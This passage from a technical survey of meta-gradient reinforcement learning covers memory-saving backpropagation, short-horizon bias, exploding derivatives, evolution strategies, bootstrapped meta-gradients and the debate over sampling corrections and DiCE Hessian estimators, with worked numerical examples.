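Another test used models with 44 million to 16 billion parameters. For the largest model, dynamic memory fell to about a tenth of the default program's on GPUs and to about 4 percent on TPUs. From 1 billion parameters upward, the default program needs more than ten times the memory of any available processor, so the comparison at those sizes is with the memory it would need if it could run.

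MixFlow-MG doesn't shrink the static memory, which holds the saved parameters and optimizer state and grows in proportion to $T$. When Kemaev and colleagues count both kinds of memory, the total for the larger models falls by a factor of 4 to 6 instead of 10 to 25. In the example with 20 updates, 24 of the 34 GB are static. Reducing the other 10 GB by 75 percent brings the total to 26.5 GB. Saving the gradients would add 0.4 GB per update, or 8 GB, and cancel the gain. MixFlow-MG is therefore most useful when activations take up most of the memory and the unroll is short.

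Kemaev and colleagues suggest ways to reduce static memory too, such as dividing it among several processors or reversing the updates as Maclaurin and colleagues did. Kemaev and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, and they found the savings less regular in small models, so the benefit for an agent with a small policy network is uncertain.

### Replaying a whole training run

Maclaurin and colleagues rejected checkpointing for large networks trained for thousands of updates, because even saving the parameters at a fraction of the updates would take too much memory. Engstrom and colleagues solved this problem with REPLAY, which applies checkpointing repeatedly.

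Suppose training takes 1,000 updates. REPLAY trains the network and saves its state (the parameters and optimizer values) every 100 updates. It then returns to the start of the last 100 updates and runs them again, saving every tenth state. Next it reruns the last ten updates and saves every state, differentiates through those ten, deletes their states and moves to the previous ten. It never holds more than about 30 states, and each update runs about four times. At 1.2 GB per state, this takes about 36 GB, compared with 1,200 GB to store every state.

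If REPLAY divides each stretch into $k$ parts, it stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and needs as much computation as $1 + \log_k T$ training runs. The derivative is exact, but each rerun must repeat the original updates precisely, including the order of the data and any random choices. A reinforcement learning agent would have to save its experience or use a simulator that can reproduce it.

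Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY with models of up to 2 billion parameters. In one experiment, they chose training data for a model that matches images with captions, using weights on the training examples as the meta-parameters. Training took 3,125 updates, but the weights affected training only at update 2,800, so the backward pass had to cover only the last 325 updates. Their selection improved the benchmark score over the best earlier method by about as much as that method had improved it over unfiltered data.

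REPLAY could in principle differentiate through the thousands of updates in an agent's lifetime. But η would then change only once per lifetime, and each change would take as long as several lifetimes. An exact derivative over such a long run can also be useless. Engstrom and colleagues often got infinite derivatives from standard training methods and had to modify the training to get useful ones.

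### Keeping only the last updates

Truncation saves memory and time but makes the derivative approximate. *PERK* (Chen, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) uses truncation to train language models to answer questions about long documents. In the inner loop, four gradient steps on a document store its contents in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The model then answers questions without seeing the document again. The outer loop uses the errors in those answers to improve the adapter's starting weights.

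With truncation, all four updates run during training, but the software stores the computation for only the last few. Documents longer than about 1,000 tokens didn't fit on a processor with 93 GB of memory under full unrolling. Truncation let Chen and colleagues train on documents of 8,000 tokens, and for the longest ones they differentiated through only the last update.

They measured how much accuracy was lost by differentiating through fewer updates, using an easy task in which the model had to find a single fact in a short document. A model with half a billion parameters answered every question correctly when they differentiated through the last two, three or all four updates. Its accuracy was 98.8 percent with only the last update and 92.4 percent with none. Checkpointing would also have saved memory without changing the derivative, but it would have required running the updates again.

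These results may be too optimistic for learned rewards. PERK's meta-parameters are the starting weights, which influence the final weights even when the software ignores how the updates depend on them, so the model could still learn with no differentiated updates. A reward network affects the policy only through the updates. Leaving an update out of the differentiation therefore removes that update's entire contribution to the meta-gradient, and leaving them all out would make the meta-gradient zero.

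## What goes wrong with short unrolls and with long ones

A change in η affects every later update, but a short unroll leaves out the effects on updates beyond its end. Veeriah and colleagues therefore call a meta-gradient myopic if it measures performance after only one update. A long unroll includes more of these effects but needs more memory, and even with unlimited memory, its derivative can be too large or too noisy for the outer loop to use.

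### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied the problem with a very simple meta-parameter, the learning rate (the step size α). Their learner has to reach the bottom of a bowl that is steep in some directions and flat in others. Each update uses a noisy estimate of where the bottom is. If direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$ and the bottom is at zero, the loss to minimize and the update are

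$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i\,\theta_i^2, \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha h_i(\theta_i - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is random noise with an average of zero. A high learning rate covers more distance but also lets in more noise, and the noise does the most damage in the steep directions.

Suppose the loss has one steep direction, with $h = 1$ and a noise variance of 1, and one flat direction, with $h = 0.01$ and no noise. The learner has used a learning rate of 0.5 for some time. In the steep direction it jitters around the minimum, with an average loss of 0.167. In the flat direction it is still 10 units from the minimum, which adds 0.5 and brings the total loss to 0.667.

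Another update at a rate of 0.5 brings the total loss to 0.662, while an update at 0.25 brings it to 0.623, because smaller steps immediately reduce the jitter. An outer loop that minimizes the loss one update ahead therefore lowers the rate, then lowers it again at the next update. Within 100 updates the rate falls to about 0.02, and the learner hardly moves in the flat direction. After 500 updates the loss is still about 0.40, compared with about 0.015 if the learner keeps the rate at 0.5 for 450 updates and lowers it gradually over the last 50.

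Wu and colleagues ran a version with 1,000 directions for 250 updates, tuning momentum as well as the learning rate. The schedule tuned for the loss one update ahead finished with a loss of 63.86, worse than the 42.19 reached with the best constant settings. A schedule tuned for the loss at the final update reached 4.25. The bias disappeared when they removed the noise. They also proved that, without momentum, looking one update ahead is optimal if the curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The bias therefore requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present in neural network training.

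Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. After 20,000 updates, the training loss was more than 1,000 times higher with a schedule tuned for the loss after 100 updates than with one tuned for the loss after 20,000. In another test, the outer loop adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five updates ahead. On two image-recognition tasks, the rate soon fell to very small values regardless of where it started, and learning became very slow. The outer loop had far more computation than would be practical, so the poor results came from the short-sighted objective, not from a failure to optimize it.

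### The effect on exploration

Exploration can also lower the return at first and raise it only later. Suppose an intrinsic reward for entering unvisited rooms makes the agent spend a tenth of its time exploring, which lowers its extrinsic return by 10 percent. After 20 updates with this reward, the agent would find a room that doubles the return. An outer loop that unrolls only five updates measures the 10 percent loss but not the gain, so it reduces the intrinsic reward, and the agent may never find the room.

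The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021), although it tuned an exploration setting instead of a reward network. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the values swap every 100,000 steps. The agent has no memory, so it has to explore again after each swap. It trains with a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy is. A small network sets the bonus's coefficient based on recent rewards, and the network's weights are the meta-parameters.

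When the outer loop maximized only the return, it kept reducing the entropy until the agent could no longer adapt to a swap. Adding an entropy bonus to the outer objective prevented this, and the agent then did better than one with the best fixed weight. But the bonus builds in the designer's judgment that exploration is worthwhile, which the outer loop was supposed to learn. Even with the bonus, unrolling more updates brought no clear benefit.

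### Exploding and vanishing derivatives

In the formula for several updates, the effect of η on an early update is multiplied by one factor of $I + \alpha H_k$ for each later update. With a single policy parameter, each factor is a number. If every factor is 1.1, 100 later updates multiply the early effect by $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, and if every factor is 0.9, they multiply it by about 0.00003.

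The factor depends on the shape of the inner objective. Near a peak, $H$ is negative, so policies that start slightly apart climb to the same place and the factor is below 1. In a valley between two peaks, $H$ is positive, so policies on either side of the lowest point move apart and the factor is above 1. If a peak is so sharp that $\alpha H$ is below −2, the factor is below −1 and each update overshoots the peak by more than the last. A neural network has many directions with different factors, and one direction that keeps growing can dominate the derivative.

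A vanishing derivative can be correct, since the policy may end up at the same peak whatever happens early in training. But an outer loop that scores only the final policy then gets almost no information about which early rewards are best.

An exploding derivative can be correct but useless. In *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018), Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran gradient descent with momentum on a curve with two valleys. With little momentum, the learner stopped in the first valley. With more, it reached the second, deeper valley, and with still more it swung back and forth before settling in one of them. After many updates, the final loss therefore jumps at certain momentum values. Near a jump, the derivative is enormous but describes only a tiny range of momentum values. Real networks can be just as sensitive. When Metz and colleagues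 trained a small one for 40 updates, learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484 produced drastically different final weights.

Short unrolls also failed in their experiments, where an outer loop tuned the Adam optimizer's learning rate over 10,000 updates, starting near the best value. With short unrolls, the outer loop moved the rate in the wrong direction and made the results worse, while unrolls of 1,000 updates or more improved them.

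Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, found the same explosion in other long computations, including a simulation of a four-legged robot called Ant. The product there has one matrix per physics simulation step instead of one per policy update, but the mathematics is the same. For one randomly initialized policy, many of the factors were larger than 1 and the gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps. When the researchers shrank that policy's weights to a hundredth of their original values, most of the factors were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode.

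Training the robot by differentiating through 400 steps of simulation produced no useful policy, even after an extensive search over settings. Limiting the size of the gradient didn't help either. Truncation worked only for a narrow range of window lengths. With very short windows the robot learned to lunge forward a little, and with long ones it learned nothing. PPO, which doesn't differentiate through the simulator, easily beat all of these attempts.

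Averaging over random runs made the robot's objective look smooth, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with the number of steps. The error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so a gradient with 100 times the standard deviation needs 10,000 times as many samples for the same accuracy.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the product of matrices because they never differentiate through the updates. Let $F(\eta)$ be the extrinsic score after training with meta-parameters η. The method draws a random perturbation ε, in which each entry has variance σ², trains once with η + ε and once with η − ε, and compares the scores:

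$$\hat g = \frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma^2}\,\big[F(\eta + \varepsilon) - F(\eta - \varepsilon)\big]$$

If the first run scores higher, the outer loop moves η in the direction of ε. Averaged over many perturbations, $\hat g$ equals the gradient of a smoothed objective, which is the average of $F$ over settings near η. For example, suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 when η passes 0.5. The ordinary derivative is 0 on both sides of the jump. With a σ of 0.1, the smoothed objective has a slope of about 4 at the jump and about 2.4 at η = 0.4, so the outer loop can move η toward the higher score.

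The method needs little memory and runs easily on many processors, but it needs more runs as the number of meta-parameters grows, because each pair of runs measures the slope in only one random direction. If $F$ is nearly linear over the size of the perturbations and there are $P$ meta-parameters, the estimate from one pair has a total variance of $P + 1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. Reducing the noise to the size of the gradient therefore takes $P + 1$ pairs, which is six runs for γ and λ and about 20,000 for a reward network with 10,000 weights. The outer loop can use noisier estimates, but then it has to take smaller steps.

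In 2018, Metz and colleagues combined backpropagation with evolution strategies in an outer loop that trained a learned optimizer, a small network of about 1,000 weights that computes the weight updates for another network. They estimated the gradient of the smoothed objective with both methods and relied more on the less noisy estimate. Early in outer training, backpropagation's estimate had about 100,000 times less variance than that of evolution strategies, but later it had about 10²⁰ times more. Combining the estimates worked better than using either alone. The team also gradually lengthened the unroll from 50 to 10,000 updates, and the resulting optimizer trained small image classifiers faster than carefully tuned standard optimizers.

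### Persistent evolution strategies

With ordinary evolution strategies, η changes only once per full training run. Splitting the run into short windows allows more frequent changes but brings back short-horizon bias, because each perturbation gets credit only for the score in its own window. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) introduced a method that removes this bias.

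Their method trains $N$ copies of the learner side by side. In each window, every copy gets a new perturbation and continues from where it stopped. It also keeps ξ, the sum of all its perturbations so far. The estimate for a window multiplies the copy's score $F$ in that window by this sum:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \xi^{(i)}\,F^{(i)}$$

If one copy receives a perturbation of 0.1 in the first window and −0.02 in the second, ordinary evolution strategies would multiply the second window's score by −0.02. The persistent version multiplies it by the sum of the two perturbations, 0.08, so the gradient estimate also includes the first perturbation's delayed effect.

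The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed objective as long as η stays fixed. In practice η changes after every window, so the copies still partly reflect older values, and the outer loop needs small steps to limit the resulting error. Each copy has to store its own policy parameters and ξ, but the memory doesn't grow with the length of training. The dependence on $P$ remains, and the noise can also grow with the number of windows. In Vicol and colleagues' test on a text of 10,000 characters, the noise first fell and then rose steadily as they cut the text into more windows. When the computation is differentiable, backpropagating through just the latest window can reduce the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

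One experiment tuned a learning-rate schedule for a run of 5,000 updates, using windows of 10 or 100 updates. Ordinary evolution strategies settled on a poor schedule, while persistent evolution strategies found the right one. The persistent version also trained a better learned optimizer, using windows of only 4 updates in a run of 1,000. In a reinforcement learning test with a simulated swimmer, it learned from parts of episodes about as well as ordinary evolution strategies did from whole episodes, but it trained the policy directly, with no inner loop. None of the experiments trained a reward network, which could have far more weights than the 29 settings in the largest tuning experiment.

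### Mixing several unroll lengths

In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured how unroll length affects a meta-gradient agent that still relies on backpropagation, and proposed averaging over several lengths. Their agent used A2C to play Snake on a 12 × 12 grid, where the maximum score is 143. It learned four meta-parameters: γ, λ and the weights of two loss terms.

The agent makes $n$ trial updates, differentiates through them to change η, then keeps only the first update and discards the others. The amount of data behind its actual policy updates is therefore the same for every $n$, and only the quality of the meta-gradient differs. The mixed version computes a meta-gradient $g_i$ after each trial update $i$ and averages them, with less weight on the longer unrolls:

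$$g_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1-\kappa}{1-\kappa^n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\kappa^{i-1} g_i, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

For $n = 3$, the weights are about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. The results below are averages over three runs, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to one update.

| Trial updates | Final score | Noise in the meta-gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
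| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

The longer unrolls failed because of noise. When Bonnet and colleagues reduced the noise in a small prediction task by averaging 256 meta-gradients for each change to η, longer unrolls gave better results. In Snake, mixing didn't raise the best score, but it made the choice of length matter much less, since five mixed updates did about as well as three. Each setting had only three runs, which is few given how widely the scores with one trial update varied. The method also uses a lot of experience, because the agent plays the game for every trial update and then discards most of those updates.

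### A closer approximation to the full product

Another way to improve on truncation is to keep different terms of the derivative. Zhang, Jaeger Mountain and colleagues (2026), in *Binomial Gradient-Based Meta-Learning for Enhanced Meta-Gradient Estimation*, worked on MAML, where the meta-parameters are a network's starting weights and the derivative contains a single product of all the factors. Truncation keeps the last few factors and replaces the others with 1. The binomial estimator multiplies out the whole product and drops the terms that contain more than $L$ Hessians:

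$$\prod_{k}(I + \alpha H_k) \approx I + \alpha\sum_k H_k + \alpha^2\sum_{j<k} H_j H_k + \cdots$$

If each of ten updates contributes a factor of 0.9, the full product is 0.349. Truncation to the last three updates gives 0.729, while the binomial estimator with $L = 3$ gives 1 − 1 + 0.45 − 0.12 = 0.33. The binomial estimator uses information from all ten updates, and many of its Hessian-vector products can run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues prove that under mild conditions its error shrinks faster than exponentially as $L$ grows.

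This addresses the error from truncating a given unroll, but it doesn't extend the unroll, so it still misses any effect after the last update. If the exact derivative explodes, an accurate approximation will explode too.

### Bootstrapped meta-gradients

Flennerhag and colleagues' own method takes later updates into account without differentiating through them. Starting from the current policy parameters, the agent makes $M$ updates with the learned signals and reaches $\theta_M(\eta)$. It then keeps going for $L$ more updates. The first $L - 1$ use the learned signals, and the last uses the ordinary objective with extrinsic reward. The result is a target, $\tilde\theta$. The outer loop treats the target as fixed and changes η so that the earlier policy would have been closer to it:

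$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, \mu\big(\tilde\theta,\, \theta_M(\eta)\big)$$

Here μ measures how different the two policies are, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. The name "bootstrapped" comes from value functions, which also learn from their own later predictions.

In the junction example, the first update gave θ′ = 0.05η, so with η = 4 the robot turns right with probability 0.55. Suppose several more updates raise that probability to 0.7. The derivative of the divergence with respect to θ′ is 0.55 − 0.7 = −0.15, and multiplying by 0.05 gives a derivative of −0.0075 with respect to η. The outer loop therefore raises η, so that next time a single update moves the policy further toward where the additional updates would have taken it.

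The final update on the extrinsic objective is essential. In the grid experiment, when Flennerhag and colleagues built the target entirely from the learned signals, the outer loop pushed the entropy bonus to its maximum and performance collapsed. Because the target came from the same signals it was used to train, nothing tied those signals to the task.

The paper also proves a guarantee for the case without noise and with small step sizes. Let $v$ be the direction in which an ordinary meta-gradient step would move the policy parameters. The change in extrinsic return is then approximately

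$$\Delta J^{\text{ex}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big[\mu\big(\tilde\theta, \theta_M\big) - \mu\big(\tilde\theta, \theta_M + \alpha v\big)\Big]$$

The return improves if a small step in that direction brings the policy closer to the target. Many targets satisfy this condition, and some give a larger improvement than the ordinary meta-gradient. But the guarantee covers only the return right after the $M$ updates. It doesn't prove that the method overcomes short-horizon bias, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

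In the grid with swapping rewards, the method kept the entropy adjustable without any entropy bonus in the outer objective, provided the target was far enough ahead. The range of the learned weight collapsed with $L = 1$ but stayed wide with $L = 7$. Averaged over 50 runs, differentiating through one update and continuing for seven more earned more reward than an ordinary meta-gradient through all eight. But a target too far ahead slowed adaptation. In a related test with a Q-learning agent, the method learned how often to take random actions and outperformed the best fixed rate. An ordinary meta-gradient can't easily learn this rate, because it affects how the agent acts but doesn't appear in the update rule.

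On the 57 Atari games, Flennerhag and colleagues compared the method with their own version of STACX, the self-tuning agent with auxiliary tasks. STACX's median score after 200 million frames, averaged over three runs, was about 350 percent of the human level. With $M = L = 1$, the bootstrapped version reached about 500 percent from the same data, and about 520 percent when it also matched the value function's predictions. Extending the target to $L = 4$ and adjusting the limit on the gradient size raised the score to about 610 percent.

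The longer horizon accounted for only about 30 percent of the total gain on Atari. About 45 percent came from building the target with RMSProp, an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately, and about 25 percent from comparing policies by their outputs instead of their weights. Most of the gain came from an outer objective that is easier to optimize, even over a single update.

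## Credit for the experience that earlier updates produced

A learned reward changes what the policy learns from the data it has, and the changed policy then collects different data for the next update. Plain backpropagation accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the recorded states and actions as fixed.

The main benefit of a reward that encourages exploration may be the new data it leads the agent to collect. Suppose a bonus for entering unvisited rooms makes the maze robot more likely to find the exit in its second batch of episodes. Plain backpropagation holds the data fixed, so its gradient leaves out this benefit and includes only the bonus's effect of drawing the policy toward new rooms and away from the exit. It would probably lower the bonus.

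### The sampling correction

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*, derived an estimator that includes the effect on the data. It is unbiased, meaning its average equals the true meta-gradient. They used it to learn starting weights and step sizes, but the derivation works for any η.

Let $D_i$ be the batch of episodes that the agent collects with parameters $\theta_i$ and uses for its next update. Averaged over all the batches that could occur, the extrinsic return after $M$ updates is

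$$J(\eta) = \sum_{D_0, \ldots, D_{M-1}} p(D_0 \mid \theta_0)\; p(D_1 \mid \theta_1) \cdots p(D_{M-1} \mid \theta_{M-1})\; J^{\text{ex}}(\theta_M)$$

Every θ after the first depends on η, so η affects the final return and also the probabilities in front of it. The product rule gives one term for each factor. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the result is again an average over batches:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla J^{\text{ex}}(\theta_M)\,\frac{d\theta_M}{d\eta} \;+\; J^{\text{ex}}(\theta_M)\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} \nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(D_j \mid \theta_j)\,\frac{d\theta_j}{d\eta}\Big]$$

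The first term is the ordinary meta-gradient, and the second is the sampling correction. If a batch led to a high final return, the correction moves η in the direction that would have made that batch more likely. The agent can compute this correction without a model of the environment, because only the policy's part of the batch's probability depends on θ. The derivative of $\log p(D_j \mid \theta_j)$ is therefore the sum of $\nabla \log \pi$ over every action in the batch.

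The correction is zero for a single update from fixed starting parameters, because the agent collected the only batch, $D_0$, with $\theta_0$, which doesn't depend on η. With two updates, η influences $\theta_1$ and therefore the second batch, so the correction matters. If η is the starting weights $\theta_0$ themselves, even the first batch needs a correction. Accordingly, the formula that Al-Shedivat and colleagues use for their agents corrects the first batch for the starting weights but not for the step sizes.

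LIRPG therefore loses nothing within its one-update objective by omitting the correction. MODAC also omits it, but unrolls five updates. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) list several other methods without the correction, including bootstrapped meta-gradients. They know of no algorithm that combines it with truncation. The method for lifetime rewards seems to be an exception, because its lifetime return already credits actions for the data they provide.

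Al-Shedivat and colleagues tested their agents on a six-legged robot that gradually lost the use of two legs, and on simulated sumo wrestling against opponents that kept improving. Their agents generally adapted better from a few episodes than agents that didn't adapt, adapted through memory, or continued training. None of these comparisons removes the correction, so they don't show how much it contributed.

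### Two pulls of the bandit

In the two-armed bandit, arm a gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and arm b gives 0. The parameter η is an intrinsic reward for pulling a. Suppose the agent starts at θ = 0 and η = 0 and makes two updates, each based on one pull.

If the first pull is b, the update is zero and η has had no effect yet. If it is a, the update gives $\theta_1 = 0.5\,(1+\eta)$, and the agent pulls a again with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. A small increase in η raises that probability by 0.1175 times the increase. If the agent does pull a again, the probability of choosing a after training is 0.706. If it pulls b, the probability stays at 0.622. A second pull of a is therefore worth 0.084, and since the first pull is a half of the time, the effect of η on the data contributes

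$$0.5 \times 0.1175 \times 0.084 \approx 0.0049$$

to the meta-gradient. Plain backpropagation gives 0.1006 on average, while the true derivative is 0.1056, so the missing term is just under 5 percent of the total. It is small here because one more pull of a known good arm teaches the agent little. It would be much larger if the second batch decided whether the agent ever found the exit.

The correction is also hard to estimate. A single run that starts with a gives an estimate of 0.133 if the second pull is a and −0.194 if it is b, and a run that starts with b gives 0. The agent would need to average about 500 runs just to reduce the standard error to the size of the correction.

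### Noise that grows with the batch

Larger batches make the sampling correction noisier, although they usually make gradients less noisy. An ordinary policy gradient credits an action only for rewards in its own episode and averages over the episodes. Every episode in a batch influences the update, so the correction has to credit all of them for the returns that follow the update. It therefore adds up the log-probability terms of the whole batch and multiplies the total by the later return.

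As the number of episodes in a batch, $N$, grows, each episode's influence on the update shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but its random term in the sum stays the same size, so the variance of the correction grows in proportion to $N$. Running more lifetimes in parallel still reduces the noise, but each one needs its own agent and data.

A2C subtracts the value function's prediction from the return to reduce noise. Vuorio and colleagues show that this biases the correction if the value function has trained on the same earlier batches, because a baseline is harmless only when it is independent of the data whose log-probability it multiplies. In a small maze, the subtraction reduced the noise but also moved the average estimate away from the true meta-gradient.

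They suggest multiplying the correction by a weight between 0 and 1, which lets a designer accept some bias to reduce noise. They also tried weights that shrink exponentially for older batches, just as a discount shrinks later rewards, but found no clear advantage in their bandit.

### The dispute over the Hessian

Most earlier work tried to fix a different part of the meta-gradient, the Hessian in the factor $I + \alpha H$. In *DiCE*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) pointed out that differentiating the usual policy-gradient code a second time doesn't give the Hessian of the expected return. The code treats the sampled returns as constants, so the second derivative omits terms that come from the sampling. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads with probability θ, and the score is 1 − θ for heads and 1 + θ for tails. The second derivative of the average score is −4, but applying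 the usual method twice gives −2.

DiCE fixes this by multiplying each reward by

$$\exp\big(\ell - \bot(\ell)\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the summed log-probability of the actions that could have influenced the reward, and ⊥ makes the software treat its contents as a constant. The factor always equals 1, so it leaves the reward unchanged. Its derivative is the derivative of $\ell$, however, so each differentiation adds the sampling term that the standard code leaves out. Foerster and colleagues proved that this gives correct derivatives of any order on average.

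DiCE's estimates can be very noisy, and later work tried to improve them. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) can use a learned value function, which lets the designer trade bias against noise. Low-variance curvature (LVC) drops the links between each action's term and earlier actions, which makes the Hessian estimate slightly biased but much less noisy.

Tang, Kozuno and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that DiCE, Loaded DiCE and LVC can all be derived from off-policy evaluation. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from data that another policy collected, for instance with importance sampling. The estimate is a function of the evaluated policy's parameters, so software can differentiate it twice to get a Hessian. Simple importance weights give DiCE, and adding a learned value function gives Loaded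 DiCE. Expanding the return in powers of the difference between the two policies and keeping only the first-order term gives LVC. They also kept the second-order term, which gave a new estimator with less bias than LVC and less noise than DiCE.

Vuorio and colleagues object that the Hessian of the expected return is the wrong quantity. An agent doesn't update on the expected return, which it can't compute. It updates on a particular batch. Once the batch is fixed, the update is an ordinary function of θ, and its derivative contains the Hessian of the sampled objective:

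$$\hat H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_n\, \nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_n)$$

Here $R_n$ is the return of episode $\tau_n$, and $\log \pi_\theta(\tau_n)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The Hessian of the expected return has an additional term:

$$H = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\Big(\nabla^2_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)^{\top}\Big)\Big]$$

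In the bandit, if the agent pulls a at θ = 0, the update moves θ to 0.5. If θ had been 0.1, the same pull would have moved it to 0.575. The new θ therefore changes by 0.75 per unit change in the old θ, which is the factor that plain backpropagation gives. DiCE instead gives a factor of 1, because the Hessian of the expected return is 0 at this point.

The additional term accounts for how a change in θ alters the data, but the sampling correction in the unbiased formula already accounts for that effect. An estimator that uses both the full correction and DiCE's Hessian therefore counts it twice. Vuorio and colleagues are right on this point. When an agent updates on sampled data, plain backpropagation gives the correct derivative of each update and omits only the sampling correction.

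### The case for the biased estimate

Tang (2021), in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, agrees that estimates of this kind are biased but argues that the bias is worth accepting. He starts from the sampling correction and replaces the return after the update with a linear approximation around the average update. He drops the constant term because it contributes nothing on average. The remaining term is the additional term in DiCE's Hessian, so methods that aimed for an unbiased Hessian had unintentionally been using an approximate sampling correction.

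In the bandit with two pulls, the approximation is very good:

| Estimator | Average meta-gradient |
|---|---|
| Plain backpropagation | 0.1006 |
| Plain backpropagation with sampling correction | 0.1056 (exact) |
| DiCE's Hessian, no sampling correction | 0.1052 |
| DiCE's Hessian with sampling correction | 0.1102 |

DiCE's Hessian supplies 93 percent of the missing term because the final return is nearly a linear function of the update. The approximation would be poor if a single episode could change the policy drastically.

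The biased estimator has the advantage of averaging over the batch instead of summing. Tang shows that its bias shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ or faster, and the noise from the inner batch also falls as $N$ grows. In a one-dimensional test problem, the unbiased estimator did better with small batches but much worse with large ones. In all of the larger tasks where the agent learned starting weights, it learned faster with the biased estimator, averaged over five runs.

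Liu and colleagues defend the expected Hessian differently, by defining the true meta-gradient as the one for an agent that takes exact, noise-free updates. For that agent there is no sampling correction, DiCE's Hessian is correct, and plain backpropagation is biased whenever there is more than one update. In their small random environments, LIRPG's estimates with LVC stayed close to this target over several updates, but those from plain backpropagation barely correlated with it after five.

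They accept that an agent needs the sampling correction when it learns starting weights from sampled updates, but they consider the correction too noisy. They also question whether an unbiased meta-gradient is possible for an agent that has only one lifetime, since it can't restart or see how its later training will turn out.

Liu and colleagues also tuned γ and λ on eight Atari games with three trial updates. Adding LVC clearly improved on plain meta-gradients. But an A2C agent with fixed settings could also beat the plain version, so part of the gain from LVC may only offset harm from the meta-gradient.

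The choice of target still affects recent work. *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon, 2026) studies groups of agents, such as robots in different buildings, that learn shared starting weights without exchanging raw experience. Each agent then adapts the weights with one policy-gradient step. The objective assumes this step is exact, so optimizing it involves the Hessian of the expected return.

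They estimate the Hessian from a separate batch, which avoids the bias that can arise from multiplying two unbiased estimates made from the same data. Tang and colleagues had noted this problem but not solved it. Noise in the adaptation step still causes bias. In their experiments, estimating the Hessian was the main practical obstacle. Leaving the Hessian out takes less computation, but they prove that training can then settle at a point where the true meta-gradient isn't zero, with an error proportional to the step size α.

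### Testing the estimators against each other

Vuorio and colleagues compared the estimators on a problem small enough to compute the true meta-gradient to high precision. Their agent played 30-armed bandits with noisy rewards, and most arms had an average reward near zero. It made 29 updates, using ten pulls for each. The meta-parameters were two learning rates, one for the first eight updates and one for the other 21. With a high early rate, the agent risks settling on an arm that was merely lucky, while a low one wastes pulls.

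They started the outer loop from nine settings around a local optimum and averaged each meta-gradient over 1,000 parallel lifetimes. As a reference, they used finite differences, changing a learning rate slightly and measuring the change in return. Finite differences and the corrected estimator both converged to the local optimum, with almost identical learning curves. Plain backpropagation and DiCE both moved away from it. The linear approximation in DiCE's Hessian was evidently not accurate enough with only ten noisy pulls per update.

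In a similar bandit with a longer lifetime, they mapped the bias and variance of each estimator for different unroll lengths and correction weights. They measured bias as the distance from the true meta-gradient at 25 points around the optimum. The truncated estimators used random windows of updates from the lifetime.

Longer unrolls generally reduced the bias, but a slightly longer unroll can have more bias than a shorter one. A larger correction weight also tended to reduce the bias, but sometimes increased it, because the correction contains the derivatives $d\theta_j/d\eta$, and truncation makes these wrong too. Only the full unroll with the full correction had no bias, and its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-update unroll without correction. Part of this gap arises because the one-update estimates were about ten times smaller than the true gradient.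 For the same increase in variance, lengthening the unroll reduced the bias more than raising the correction weight did.

The comparison also included evolution strategies, which need no sampling correction because each run collects its own data and is scored on the result. In one case they had lower variance than the unbiased estimator. Their noise grows more slowly with lifetime length, so this advantage should increase for longer lifetimes. But this bandit had only two meta-parameters, which suits evolution strategies.

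The measured bias didn't fully predict how well the outer loop learned. When Vuorio and colleagues trained the learning rates with truncated estimators for 200,000 outer updates, larger correction weights led to better final settings, even though the correction can increase the bias at some points.

The last experiment used a full reinforcement learning problem, adapted from the grid world of Flennerhag and colleagues, with rewards that swapped every 6,400 steps. The outer loop again trained a small network that set the strength of the entropy bonus, this time with unrolls of 8, 16, 32 or 64 updates.

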